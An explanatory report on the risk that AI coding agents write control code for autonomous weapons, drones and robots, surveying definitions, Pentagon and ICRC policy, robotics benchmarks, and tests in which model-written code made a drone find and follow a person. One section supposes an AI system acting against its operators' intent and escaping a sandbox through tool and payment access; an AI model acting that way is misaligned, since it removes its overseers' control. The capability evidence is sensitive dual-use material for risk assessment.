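# Risks from AI systems that write and run code to build autonomous weapons or robots

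## The risk and the terms needed to discuss it

AI models can now write a computer program, run it, read the output and correct the mistakes. Some of the programs they write steer drones and robots. These abilities raise the question of whether an AI can write the program for an autonomous weapon and activate the weapon.

Writing code happens entirely on a computer, and AI systems already do a good deal of it. Building a working weapon or robot also requires getting parts, assembling them, testing the machine outdoors, finding out why it crashed and trying again, and much of this still needs people and workshops. AI systems can therefore do part of the job, and the danger depends on who does the rest. That could be a person with a grudge, an army with factories or, as is usual in films, the AI itself.

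### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomous" can be confusing here because people apply it both to the system that writes the code and to the machine that runs it. A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it write code, run it, read the output and try again without a person at each step. Its autonomy depends on how much work it does before a person checks it, and its role can end when the program is finished. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its autonomy begins when the program starts running on the machine.

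Either kind can exist without the other. A coding agent might work unsupervised on a program that only holds a camera level, while a team of engineers might write by hand a program that picks targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an essay on US military terms, describes two real drones. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s. The Altius, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on whether to strike. Both designs predate today's coding agents, so presumably people wrote their software. The examples in the bottom row of the table are plausible but hypothetical.

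| | A person steers the machine or approves each target | The machine selects targets and acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the code** | Altius, as Anduril described its use in 2023 | Harpy, in service since the early 1990s |
| **A coding agent writes the code** | A coding agent writes the map display for a drone that a pilot flies by hand | A coding agent writes target-selection software, which an armed force then tests and loads on a drone |

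The stranger's question is about the bottom right-hand cell. But a ban on coding agents would not have stopped the Harpy, and a drone with a human pilot can kill people whether a person or an AI wrote its software.

The table leaves out where the AI model runs while the weapon is in the field. An on-board model runs on the machine itself and needs no link to a data centre. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains why this became a point of dispute. When OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, it promised to keep its models in the cloud and off the devices. The reasoning was that a weapon which depends on a distant model stops working when the enemy cuts the link, so a truly autonomous weapon must carry its model with it. The objection is that drones like those already flying in Ukraine often combine a small on-board model,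 which recognises objects, with heavier computing elsewhere, so a large model can contribute to a killing without being on the drone.

The objection applies even more to code, because a coding agent may finish its work weeks before launch. Cutting the link to a data centre does not affect a program that somebody has already loaded.

### Who wants the weapon

This subject covers three cases: people who use AI to make weapons, armed forces that put AI into weapons, and AI systems that might build machines nobody asked for. They share some technology but little else. An army's success with a drone is weak evidence of what one person could build in a garage, and neither is evidence of whether an AI system would try to build anything without a request.

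The fear is that a coding agent could supply the skills that a person building a weapon in a garage lacks. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person achieves with AI help than with the best other help available, such as books, search engines or a knowledgeable friend. An AI model that repeats what a textbook explains equally well provides no uplift. We also learn little from a model's raw score on a programming test without a baseline, which is the result from a human, or a human working with AI, to compare it with.

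Large-scale harm comes from copying. Once a program works, a second copy costs nothing, and an attacker doesn't need to find a pilot for each machine. The machines still cost money, so their number limits the damage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists proliferation and misuse outside armed conflict among the problems of autonomous weapons but does not analyze either.

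AI companies try to block such requests, partly with classifiers. A classifier is a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags forbidden ones. It works only where the company can see the requests and answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision.

Armed forces have the money, factories and legal authority that a private attacker lacks, so the main worry is that their weapons will do something commanders did not intend. The error could be repeated many times, because a fleet that runs the same software shares the same mistakes. The ICRC warns that a person or object other than the intended target could trigger a strike, and it also lists hacking, deception by the enemy and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. Speed makes each of these risks worse. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg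 story published by NDTV, reports that Pentagon planners expect AI to "increase the tempo of operations". The story covers targeting doctrine that the department approved in April 2026, which also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. If two armies both move at that pace, their commanders may have very little time to discover that the first shot was an error. This escalation scenario is hypothetical, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

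The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects "in an operational environment" (radio station KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and a team that found a risk may simply have looked harder than the others. It is more troubling that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

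Not all of those projects are weapons, and the survey does not show how much of their code came from an AI. Still, AI-written code can enter military systems through ordinary software development. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on what the department calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. A procedure for AI-assisted programming suggests that the Pentagon expects its programmers to use these tools, but it does not prove that such code runs in any weapon.

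The last case, an AI system acting on its own initiative, is the most speculative and the closest to the killer robot of film. It is an example of a general problem called loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop it. An unwanted action that an operator notices and halts is a malfunction rather than loss of control. Governments also use the opposite term, "controllability", which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

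How far such a system could get would depend on its tool access, meaning the things outside the model that it may act on, such as files, a network, accounts, payments or a robot. Developers often run coding agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate running code from everything outside it. An agent in a sound sandbox can write a program for a robot but has no robot to run it on. An agent with a payment account and a network connection could do more, but it would still need people, or machines that people had already built, for anything physical. The harm could in principle outgrow the other two cases, since no human aim would limit it and many copies of one system could run at once, but in practice every physical step would be an obstacle.

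### From a request to a deployed machine

Those steps are the same whoever makes the request. There are seven, and the sections that follow take them in this order.

1. Design. Someone settles what the machine must do, in what surroundings, and how large and fast it has to be.
2. Code. A programmer or a coding agent writes the software. On a drone this usually includes an autopilot, which is software that keeps a vehicle stable and on course.
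3. Simulation testing. The control code runs against a simulated vehicle before anyone loads it on a real one. A crash costs nothing here, and a coding agent can read the result and revise the code with nobody present.
4. Parts. Someone buys or makes the physical components, which takes money and time and tends to leave records.
5. Assembly. Someone puts the components together and finds out which of them do not fit or do not work.
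6. Field testing. The machine meets wind, dust, poor signals and its own manufacturing faults. Engineers speak of a simulation gap, the loss of performance when code that worked in simulation meets the real world.
7. Deployment. Someone puts the machine to use. For a weapon, that may mean using it against people who are trying to defeat it.

Code, simulation testing and much of design need only a computer. From parts onwards, the work is physical, and a mistake can destroy a machine instead of wasting a few seconds of computing. A claim that "an AI built a drone" may cover only two of these steps or all seven.

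The US military has its own checkpoints, which don't apply to a private person who builds a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding, the department's word for operational use. Among other things, the reviewers check for a legal review and for tests under realistic conditions that include an enemy's likely countermeasures. Some defensive weapons under human supervision need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirements in cases of urgent military need.

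Coding agents are also likely to make two of the directive's requirements harder to reconcile. Before fielding a weapon, the department must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After initial operational testing, any further changes must go through appropriate testing again to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. A coding agent could speed up reprogramming a great deal, but it would speed up field tests much less.

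### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No definition is universally accepted, but two are particularly influential. The ICRC (2026) describes autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". According to its 2025 paper, a sensor measures something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the system applies force when the measurement fits a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The process may use AI but need not.

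The US Department of Defense similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under both definitions, a weapon is still autonomous if a person watches it and can call off the attack. This helps to explain why well-informed people disagree about whether such weapons exist yet. The ICRC says they already do, since it counts some supervised defences against incoming missiles, while Transformer reports that none is fully autonomous because humans remain involved at some stage.

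The ICRC and the American directive define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, but they differ on whether to include landmines. A soldier lays a mine and leaves, and weeks later the weight of a foot or a truck sets it off. Nobody chose that victim, so the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. The harm mines have done to civilians is part of its case for new rules. The American directive does not apply to mines.

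Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the software. The ICRC counts a mine with no software as an autonomous weapon, but not a drone that only navigates by itself. This distinction matters for judging news about coding agents, because a program that flies a drone from one point to another is very different from one that decides what to attack.

The American directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but all tanks of a given model are not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it may, it is no longer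 clear that a human chose the targets.

A revision may address some of this. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and reissued it in January 2023. President Trump signed the memorandum telling the department to rewrite it on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Searches turned up no revised version, so the 2023 text remains the one to quote.

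## How an AI system writes and runs code for a machine

A coding agent programs a robot much as a person does, by repeated correction. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on programming robot arms, attributes the strength of coding agents to this repetition rather than to their first attempt.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a small wheeled robot drive forward and stop at a black line on the floor. The robot has a light sensor that points downwards.

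The agent first has to turn the request into an exact goal, because "stop at the line" could mean that the front wheels touch the line or that the whole robot stops before it. The agent then plans to drive forward, keep reading the sensor, and switch off the motors when the floor turns dark. It writes perhaps 20 lines of code and runs them.

The robot doesn't move, because the code calls a motor function by the wrong name. The computer returns an error message with the line number, and the agent corrects the name and runs the program again. The robot drives off but stops 15 centimetres past the line. The computer carried out every instruction, so it returns no error message, and the agent has to look at the recorded sensor readings. They show that the robot travels at 40 centimetres a second but checks the floor only twice a second, so it can cover 20 centimetres between checks. The agent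 changes the program to check 50 times a second, which cuts that distance to less than one centimetre, and the robot stops on the line.

The wrong name took a second to find and needed almost no checking, but the overshoot showed up only when the robot drove across the floor, and something had to detect it. In ordinary programming, software often comes with tests that an agent can run after every change. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents for physical machines, that a robot comes with no such tests. Somebody has to build a judge to decide whether the robot succeeded, and the judge can be wrong. In one comparison they cite, the best of thirteen AI judges scored 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded at handling an object, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

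The form of the feedback also affects how well a model does. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models several kinds of feedback on simulated robot tasks. Error messages and printed output helped most models. Adding the raw camera image made the results worse than text alone, perhaps because models are rarely trained on code and pictures of physical tasks together. Models did best when another model described in words what had changed in the images.

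*EmbodiedEvo* (2026) notes that editing the code does not undo what the robot has already done, so if it has knocked over a cup, the next version of the program has to start with the cup on its side. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much restarting helps by running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's coding program Codex on 391 difficult simulated tasks. It succeeded 28% of the time with only the robot's sensors and normally no restart, and 53% of the time with unlimited restarts from saved points. With a real robot, somebody has to put everything back before each restart.

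### Where the model sits while the machine works

The agent in the example finished its program before the robot started working. A model can also rewrite the program while the machine is working, or issue every command itself without a stored program.

| | Speed | Link to the model | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model writes a program once and the machine runs it alone** | As fast as the machine's own computer | None after loading | A person can read and test the whole program beforehand |
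| **The model rewrites the program while the machine works** | Fast between revisions, slow at each revision | Needed for each revision | A person can read the first version beforehand and the later ones only if there is time |
| **The model issues each command** | A wait before every command | Needed throughout | There is only a log to read afterwards |

The column on links is for a model that runs in a data centre. A model on local hardware can be slow. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that ran locally and took a median of about 4 to 43 minutes, depending on the task.

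Issuing each command is slow even with a good link. World Action Agent, a system in the same survey, averages 31 model calls and 150 seconds per attempt, or about five seconds per call. The wheeled robot would roll nearly two metres in that time. A robot arm on a table can hold still that long, but a drone has to keep flying. According to the survey, developers of drone systems therefore revise in simulation or let the model choose only from commands that the system has checked.

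Coding agents seem to control a robot differently depending on whether time passes between their commands. Wang and colleagues let agents control simulated robots however they liked. In 61% of sampled attempts where the simulation paused between commands, agents sent movements a few at a time and checked the sensors before each decision. When the simulation kept running, agents used a program in 97% of sampled attempts.

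A fixed program has the advantage of speed. It can react to its sensors, as the line robot does, but it cannot deal with a situation that its logic leaves out. In tests of VLCP, a system in the survey, a simulated robot succeeded 35.1% of the time when the model rewrote the control program at intervals during a task. The rate was 3.5% when the model wrote the program only once per attempt, although that program also received fresh sensor readings at every step.

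VLCP's single program had no practice runs, so that result does not rule out fixed programs in general. Another system, RAX, lets a coding agent practise in training scenes, test its program on a new scene and then hand over a final version that runs without the agent. On seven simulated tasks, these programs scored 78.3% on average in layouts that the agent had never explored. On one task, the time spent working out the robot's actions fell from 17 minutes in the agent's first successful attempt to about six seconds in the finished program, because the agent had done the slow work in advance.

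Many systems combine the arrangements. In *FORCA* (2026), the program runs on a robot arm without calling the model. The model then reviews the recording and revises the code for the next attempt. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), a model directs the task as it happens by choosing among tools that an agent wrote and tested earlier. Each tool carries out a whole movement locally, so the model makes far fewer decisions.

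When an AI system rewrites a robot's code between attempts or in the middle of a task, the new version may be worse than the old one. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes some simple precautions. If the new code fails its initial checks, the robot goes back to the last version that worked. The system also limits the size of every movement and sends a stop command when the program hits an error. These precautions guard against broken code and violent movements, but not against a smooth movement towards the wrong object.

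### Origins, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, early language-model robots mostly chose from a set of ready-made skills, such as "pick up the can". In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google (2022) had the model write a short program instead. They showed it a few instructions with matching code and told it which functions it could call, some for detecting objects and some for moving the robot. The model then wrote code for new instructions. For example, when it was told to move right until it saw an apple, it wrote a loop that kept the robot moving until the camera detected one.

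The programs' advantage was clearest on new instructions. In simulated multi-step tasks with coloured blocks and bowls, where both the instructions and the objects were unfamiliar, the programs succeeded 80% of the time. A language model that planned in ordinary words succeeded 64% of the time, and a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations never succeeded. The researchers also demonstrated programs on real robot arms and a kitchen robot, but gave no success rates for them. They acknowledged that the programs could do only what the supplied functions allowed, and that nobody could tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

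Code as Policies had the model write the robot's instructions, while a second line of research had it write reward functions, which are used to train robots by reinforcement learning. In this method, a controller runs repeatedly in simulation, the reward function scores its behaviour, and the training process adjusts the controller to raise the score. A reward function for the line robot might give points for approaching the line and take points away for every centimetre past it. Good reward functions are hard to write, and people usually find them by trial and error.

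*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the trial and error of writing reward functions. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained a controller with each one. GPT-4 then received a text summary of how the best candidate's training had gone and wrote another 16, and this continued for five rounds. Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot.

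Controllers trained with Eureka did less well outside the simulator. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) loaded one onto a real four-legged robot, and it failed to walk at all, a severe case of the simulation gap. A controller can earn a high simulated score by straining the motors in ways that a real robot cannot sustain, or by relying on the exact friction of the simulated floor. To address these problems, the researchers instructed the model to include safety terms in the reward function and to choose ranges for physical properties such as friction and weight. These properties then varied during training so that the controller could not depend on any single value.

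With the new controllers, the robot walked at 1.66 metres a second on average and 1.83 at best, compared with 1.32 for a controller trained with a human-designed setup. The researchers also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing setup to copy. It stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where it was loosely strapped to a support, and for more than four minutes in an outdoor run. People still had to try all 16 controllers on the real robot because they couldn't reliably pick the best one using the simulator.

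In Eureka and DrEureka, a programmer can read the reward function, but the trained controller is a neural network, and reading the network's weights does not reveal what the robot will do.

### Coding agents on robots in 2026

According to Li and colleagues, general-purpose coding agents reached robotics in 2026. Until then, researchers had mostly built a special loop around the model for each kind of robot code. After that, they could connect an agent made for ordinary software to a robot.

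In early results, AI models did clearly worse than human programmers. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. No model that wrote its program in a single pass matched the human baseline of 88.5%. The comparison favored the humans, who were seven experienced roboticists and could test and debug their code first. When the researchers gave models repeated attempts, descriptions of what had changed and a library of useful functions, the resulting system equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

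The models also depended heavily on ready-made functions. They did best when one function could pick up an object, and worse when they had to assemble that movement from basic operations. This dependence has since weakened. OpenRUA, a later system in the survey, gives a coding agent little more than a command line, the robot's standard interface and some documentation. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 99.0% on the CaP-X benchmark, though this score is not directly comparable with the single-pass results because the agent could revise its work and the simulator waited for it. On a harder pair of tests, OpenRUA scored 72.5% with Opus 5 but only 24.0% with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. A strong model can apparently write many of the functions that a weaker one needs people to supply.

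Developing programs on real robots is slower than in simulation, but it reveals problems that simulation misses. In the ACE-CaP-0 project, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms, with people resetting the scene at most ten times per task. The finished programs ran without Claude and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks. For one of those tasks, plugging in a charger, the project also tested a program developed entirely in simulation. It never succeeded on the real arm because it failed to grasp the plug. When Claude worked on the real arm and used the simulator only as an aid, the finished program succeeded every time. The difference was large, but each condition had only one development run, so the exact figures may not repeat.

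In PyRUA-REAL, another project in the survey, the time to a first success on a two-armed station ranged from about an hour and a half for putting blocks away to about 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped block into place. After 240 hours, the project still had no stored program that could plug in a network cable by itself.

Agents can now also combine the two older lines of research. In the ELEVATE system, a coding agent writes a task program for a four-legged robot with an arm. If repeated failures suggest that the robot lacks a necessary movement, the agent writes a reward function, trains a new controller in simulation and adds it to the program. The resulting programs succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on one real-world task and 16 of 20 on another.

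The broadest of these studies found more modest abilities. Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 difficult simulated tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 34% of the time with only the robot's sensors. On the 391 tasks that also had an easier version, it solved 77% with complete knowledge of the simulated world and unlimited restarts, and 30% without them. Results also depended on the program around the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the 456 tasks in Codex but 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Each agent had only one try per task, and the researchers removed many easy tasks, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on everyday jobs. The gap between 77% and 30% is more informative, because a real robot has neither complete knowledge nor free restarts.

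### An AI-written control station for a drone

Most of these robots are arms that handle objects indoors. Peter Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, tried the approach on a drone, with older AI models. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), he reports that the models wrote every line of a ground control station, the program that shows a pilot where a drone is and sends it commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". These programs usually run on a computer on the ground, but this one could also run on a small computer aboard the drone and appear to the pilot as a web page.

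Burke wrote no code, but he decided what the software should do, requested features one by one, installed each version and tested it on a bench. When something failed, he pasted the error message into the conversation and asked the model to fix it. At first he also copied the code out of a browser by hand. Later he used programming tools that let the model edit files directly, and he switched models when one kept failing at the same task. The models chose the software's overall structure, and one added a flight display that he had not requested.

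The work went through four stages. The first took about 16 hours and ended when the conversation reached its maximum length, before the software was fit to fly. The second used a model with a larger memory and reached a partial flight test after about 30 hours. The third, also about 30 hours, included the first fully successful flight. The fourth took another 30 hours, plus a final eight. In earlier flights, the map once did not update, and the drone once did not take off on command. In the final flights, which Burke calls "quite modest and simple" missions, he used the web page to arm the drone, make it take off, send it to a point on the map and bring it back, without touching his backup remote control.

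Burke estimates that the work took about 100 hours, much of it spent waiting for the models to reply. He compares this with about 2,000 hours for Cloudstation, a similar system that he and several groups of students had written over four years, and concludes that using AI took about a twentieth as much work.

The true saving is uncertain. Burke's assumptions add up to somewhat under 1,900 hours for Cloudstation, and his four stages add up to 114 hours for the new software, a ratio of about 16. But the Cloudstation figure comes from course credits rather than time sheets, and many of its programmers were students still learning. Cloudstation also had user accounts and a database meant for many drones, which the new software lacked, and Burke started the second project knowing what had worked in the first. Even if these differences halved the ratio, the saving would be large, though only for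 an expert who had built the same thing before.

The main limit Burke met was the models' memory. The finished software had about 10,000 lines, which he judged to be about as much as the models of the time could manage, and no model could process all of it at once. Changing the colour of a button was easy, but changing how information travelled between the drone and the pilot's screen was hard, because a correction in one file broke something in another. When he asked the models to reorganise the code into smaller, tidier files, they introduced many new bugs.

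That limit has probably risen. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 project, Late Autumn, in which coding agents worked unsupervised on a 9,000-line program that directs robots around a simulated warehouse. The best changes increased deliveries by 22% to 60%. Improving an existing program is different from writing one from scratch, but both require following the effects of a change through many files.

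Burke had not read the code line by line, so he flew the drone over a large empty field, set a boundary that it could not cross and kept the remote control ready. He writes that it is still unclear how to test such code for riskier flights, such as those over people. An inspector could in principle have read all 10,000 lines, but the method saves labour partly by doing without the people who would otherwise have read them.

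Burke himself also qualifies the claim that an AI wrote a drone's "brain". The drone already had an autopilot, ArduPilot, an open-source program of about a million lines that people have developed over many years. ArduPilot keeps the aircraft level, accepts commands such as "take off", "land" and "go to this position", and works out how to carry them out. The AI-written software, about 1% of the autopilot's size, only had to send these commands and display the replies. Burke thought writing the autopilot itself was beyond the models of 2025.

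An open autopilot therefore helps a model program a drone much as ready-made functions helped with the robot arms in CaP-X. The hardest part is finished before the model starts, and free simulators are available for testing the rest. The experiment is weak evidence that an AI could write flight software from scratch, but this matters less for judging risk than it might seem, because anyone can download an autopilot. It is more important that a person chose every destination and nothing in Burke's software selected a target.

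## How well AI systems program robots and drones in tests

Burke's project shows how much AI models can help an expert, but the worry over private attackers is about people without his background. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a small test comparing beginners with and without AI help.

### Eight beginners and two robot dogs

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its own researchers and engineers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to make an off-the-shelf four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own ideas, so the difference between the teams' results is a measure of how much Claude helped.

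The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get familiar with it. They then connected their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and wrote a program to steer it. The last and hardest task was to write a program that made the robot find the ball and bring it back without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the online advice about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, and the gap would probably have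 been wider without it.

Once the team without Claude had a connection to the camera, it wrote its steering program faster than Claude's team did. The program was worse, though, because the operator had to steer by occasional still images, while Claude's team had live video. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the software they had used.

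At one point Claude's team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The robot with the Claude-assisted program could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back. With only two teams and one day, one piece of bad luck, such as the false claim about the connection, can explain much of the difference between the teams. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would have gained less from having Claude and missed it less when working without it.

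### The robot dog without a team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but the model could not even connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), an account of the project's second phase, describes a repeat of the check with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The model did the rest in three trials. The researchers left out tasks that required a person to physically operate a controller.

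| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had finished | Lines of code written in total |
|---|---|---|
| **Team without Claude, 2025** | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| **Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025** | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026** | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

A fifth task, which only the team with Claude had finished, brings that team's total to 264 minutes and Opus 4.7's to about 12.

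The people had lost hours trying different ways to connect to the robot's sensors. Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way, and much of its code worked the first time. It chose an outdated method for recognising the ball, but then worked around the problem. Connecting to unfamiliar hardware had delayed the beginners longest in 2025, so a beginner with a 2026 model could start much further along.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program could put the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but controlled the pushes too poorly to get the ball there. People using the hand controller had learned to control their pushes by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the problem was the model's software rather than the robot. Ilie and colleagues think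 current models could succeed with more time and more supporting software, but they did not test this.

Software that came with the robot also handled the hardest control problems. Opus 4.7 did not have to work out how to move each leg, much as the models in Burke's project did not have to keep the drone level. However, Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements in the models. If they are right, a developer cannot prevent a model from gaining this ability just by leaving out robotics training.

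### Finding and following a person

Anthropic's next test, Project Pilot, was closer to a real misuse. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them, an ability that both rescue workers and stalkers could use. The project led to a benchmark called Drone-Bench. Andon Labs consulted Anthropic when designing the benchmark but ran the tests itself and gave Anthropic no access to them.

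Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in simulation:

1. Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a three-dimensional model and a map of obstacles.
2. Localize: work out where the drone is on the map from what its camera sees.
3. Navigate: plan a path to another room and fly it.
4. Detect: recognise the person from a photograph of their face.
5. Follow: keep the person in view at a steady distance.

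Algorithms already exist for all five sub-tasks. The hard part is choosing among them, adapting them to a particular drone and building, and making them work together. To set a baseline, Andon's staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote their own solutions with help from coding agents. Together, these solutions did the whole job on a real drone. A model passes a sub-task when its code does at least as well as the staff's.

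The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best and passed all of them except Reconstruct, where the top score was about 47% of the baseline. On the real drone, its code detected and followed a person noticeably better than the staff's code, but it could not get the drone from one room to another. Errors in its model of the office led to errors in locating the drone and planning its path, and the drone flew into a wall that the code had misidentified as a doorway.

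Fable 5 reached the baseline on four sub-tasks when scored on the best of ten simulated runs, but on only three when scored on the average. Models' average results trailed their best results by about six months, so the leading model's average results in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single-run results from the start of the year.

A best-of-ten score can make a model look much more reliable than it is. A one-in-ten chance of reaching the baseline on each run gives a 65% chance of reaching it at least once in ten runs. The best run still matters for risk, because somebody with a good simulator could have a model write ten programs and load only the best one on the drone. This depends on the simulator reliably identifying the best program, and the DrEureka researchers found that theirs could not. The average is a better guide when the first attempt has to work.

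In August 2026, NBC News reported on a cheap drone that followed a person around using facial recognition. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a short summary of that report, attributes the demonstration to "a new evaluation" of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The evaluation is almost certainly Drone-Bench, so the report should not count as separate evidence. In the summary, the drone flies through doorways in a house. Fable 5's code had failed at doorways in the office, so the drone may have been running the solution that Andon's staff wrote with coding agents. If so, the demonstration shows what AI experts can do with AI tools rather than what a model can do alone.

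The remaining gap closed quickly. On September 21, 2026, Bloj reported in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Andon Labs' benchmark. Anthropic had predicted something like this. Because the other parts already worked, one improvement in reconstruction could make the whole job possible, and the change would look sudden to anyone who watched only the final result.

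Another test suggests that models have become better at understanding indoor spaces in general. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents study about 20 photographs of an apartment and draw its floor plan. Random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human result, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 0.544. A floor plan is easier to get roughly right than a map that a drone must fly by, and the human score is far from perfect. Still, working out how rooms connect no longer looks like a particular weakness of AI models.

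An AI system passes Drone-Bench if its code performs as well as one team's code did in one office. The drones flew slowly, only a few people took part, and Andon did not test outdoors or in crowds. A faster drone would travel further before its code could correct a mistake, as the wheeled robot did when it overshot its line.

There is no wind indoors, but flying is harder in other ways because the walls are close and satellite navigation works poorly. A drone in an open field can usually get its position from satellites and may not need a map made from video, so Fable 5's trouble with doorways was a poor guide to what its code could do outside.

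### Why a chain of good steps can fail

Fable 5's drone hit a wall even though the model had passed four of the five sub-tasks. A system can be good at each step of a job and still often fail the whole job. Suppose a job has five steps, and each works 90% of the time regardless of whether the others do. All five will work about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If each step works 99% of the time, all five will work about 95% of the time, so a modest improvement in each step can make the whole job much more reliable.

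Longer chains of steps are more likely to fail. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, all 30 will succeed only 74% of the time, and getting from a request to a deployed machine can easily take more than 30 steps.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A job with five steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 90% of the time if all five fail on the same days, for example because of bad light, but only 50% of the time if each failure falls on a different day. In Drone-Bench, the failures were clearly connected. Navigation code that works well with an accurate map may be useless with a wrong one, and a single success rate for navigation would hide this.

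Retrying failed steps also raises the success rate. If a step works 90% of the time, and somebody notices each failure and retries once with the same chance of success, the step works 99% of the time. A job with five such steps then succeeds about 95% of the time, up from 59%. This helps mainly in simulation, where trying again is easy.

The 47% on Reconstruct is a model's score relative to the score of the staff's code, not the share of flights on which the map works. Because such scores are not probabilities of success, multiplying the five Drone-Bench scores together would not give the chance that a drone finds and follows someone.

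### Simulated weapons tasks

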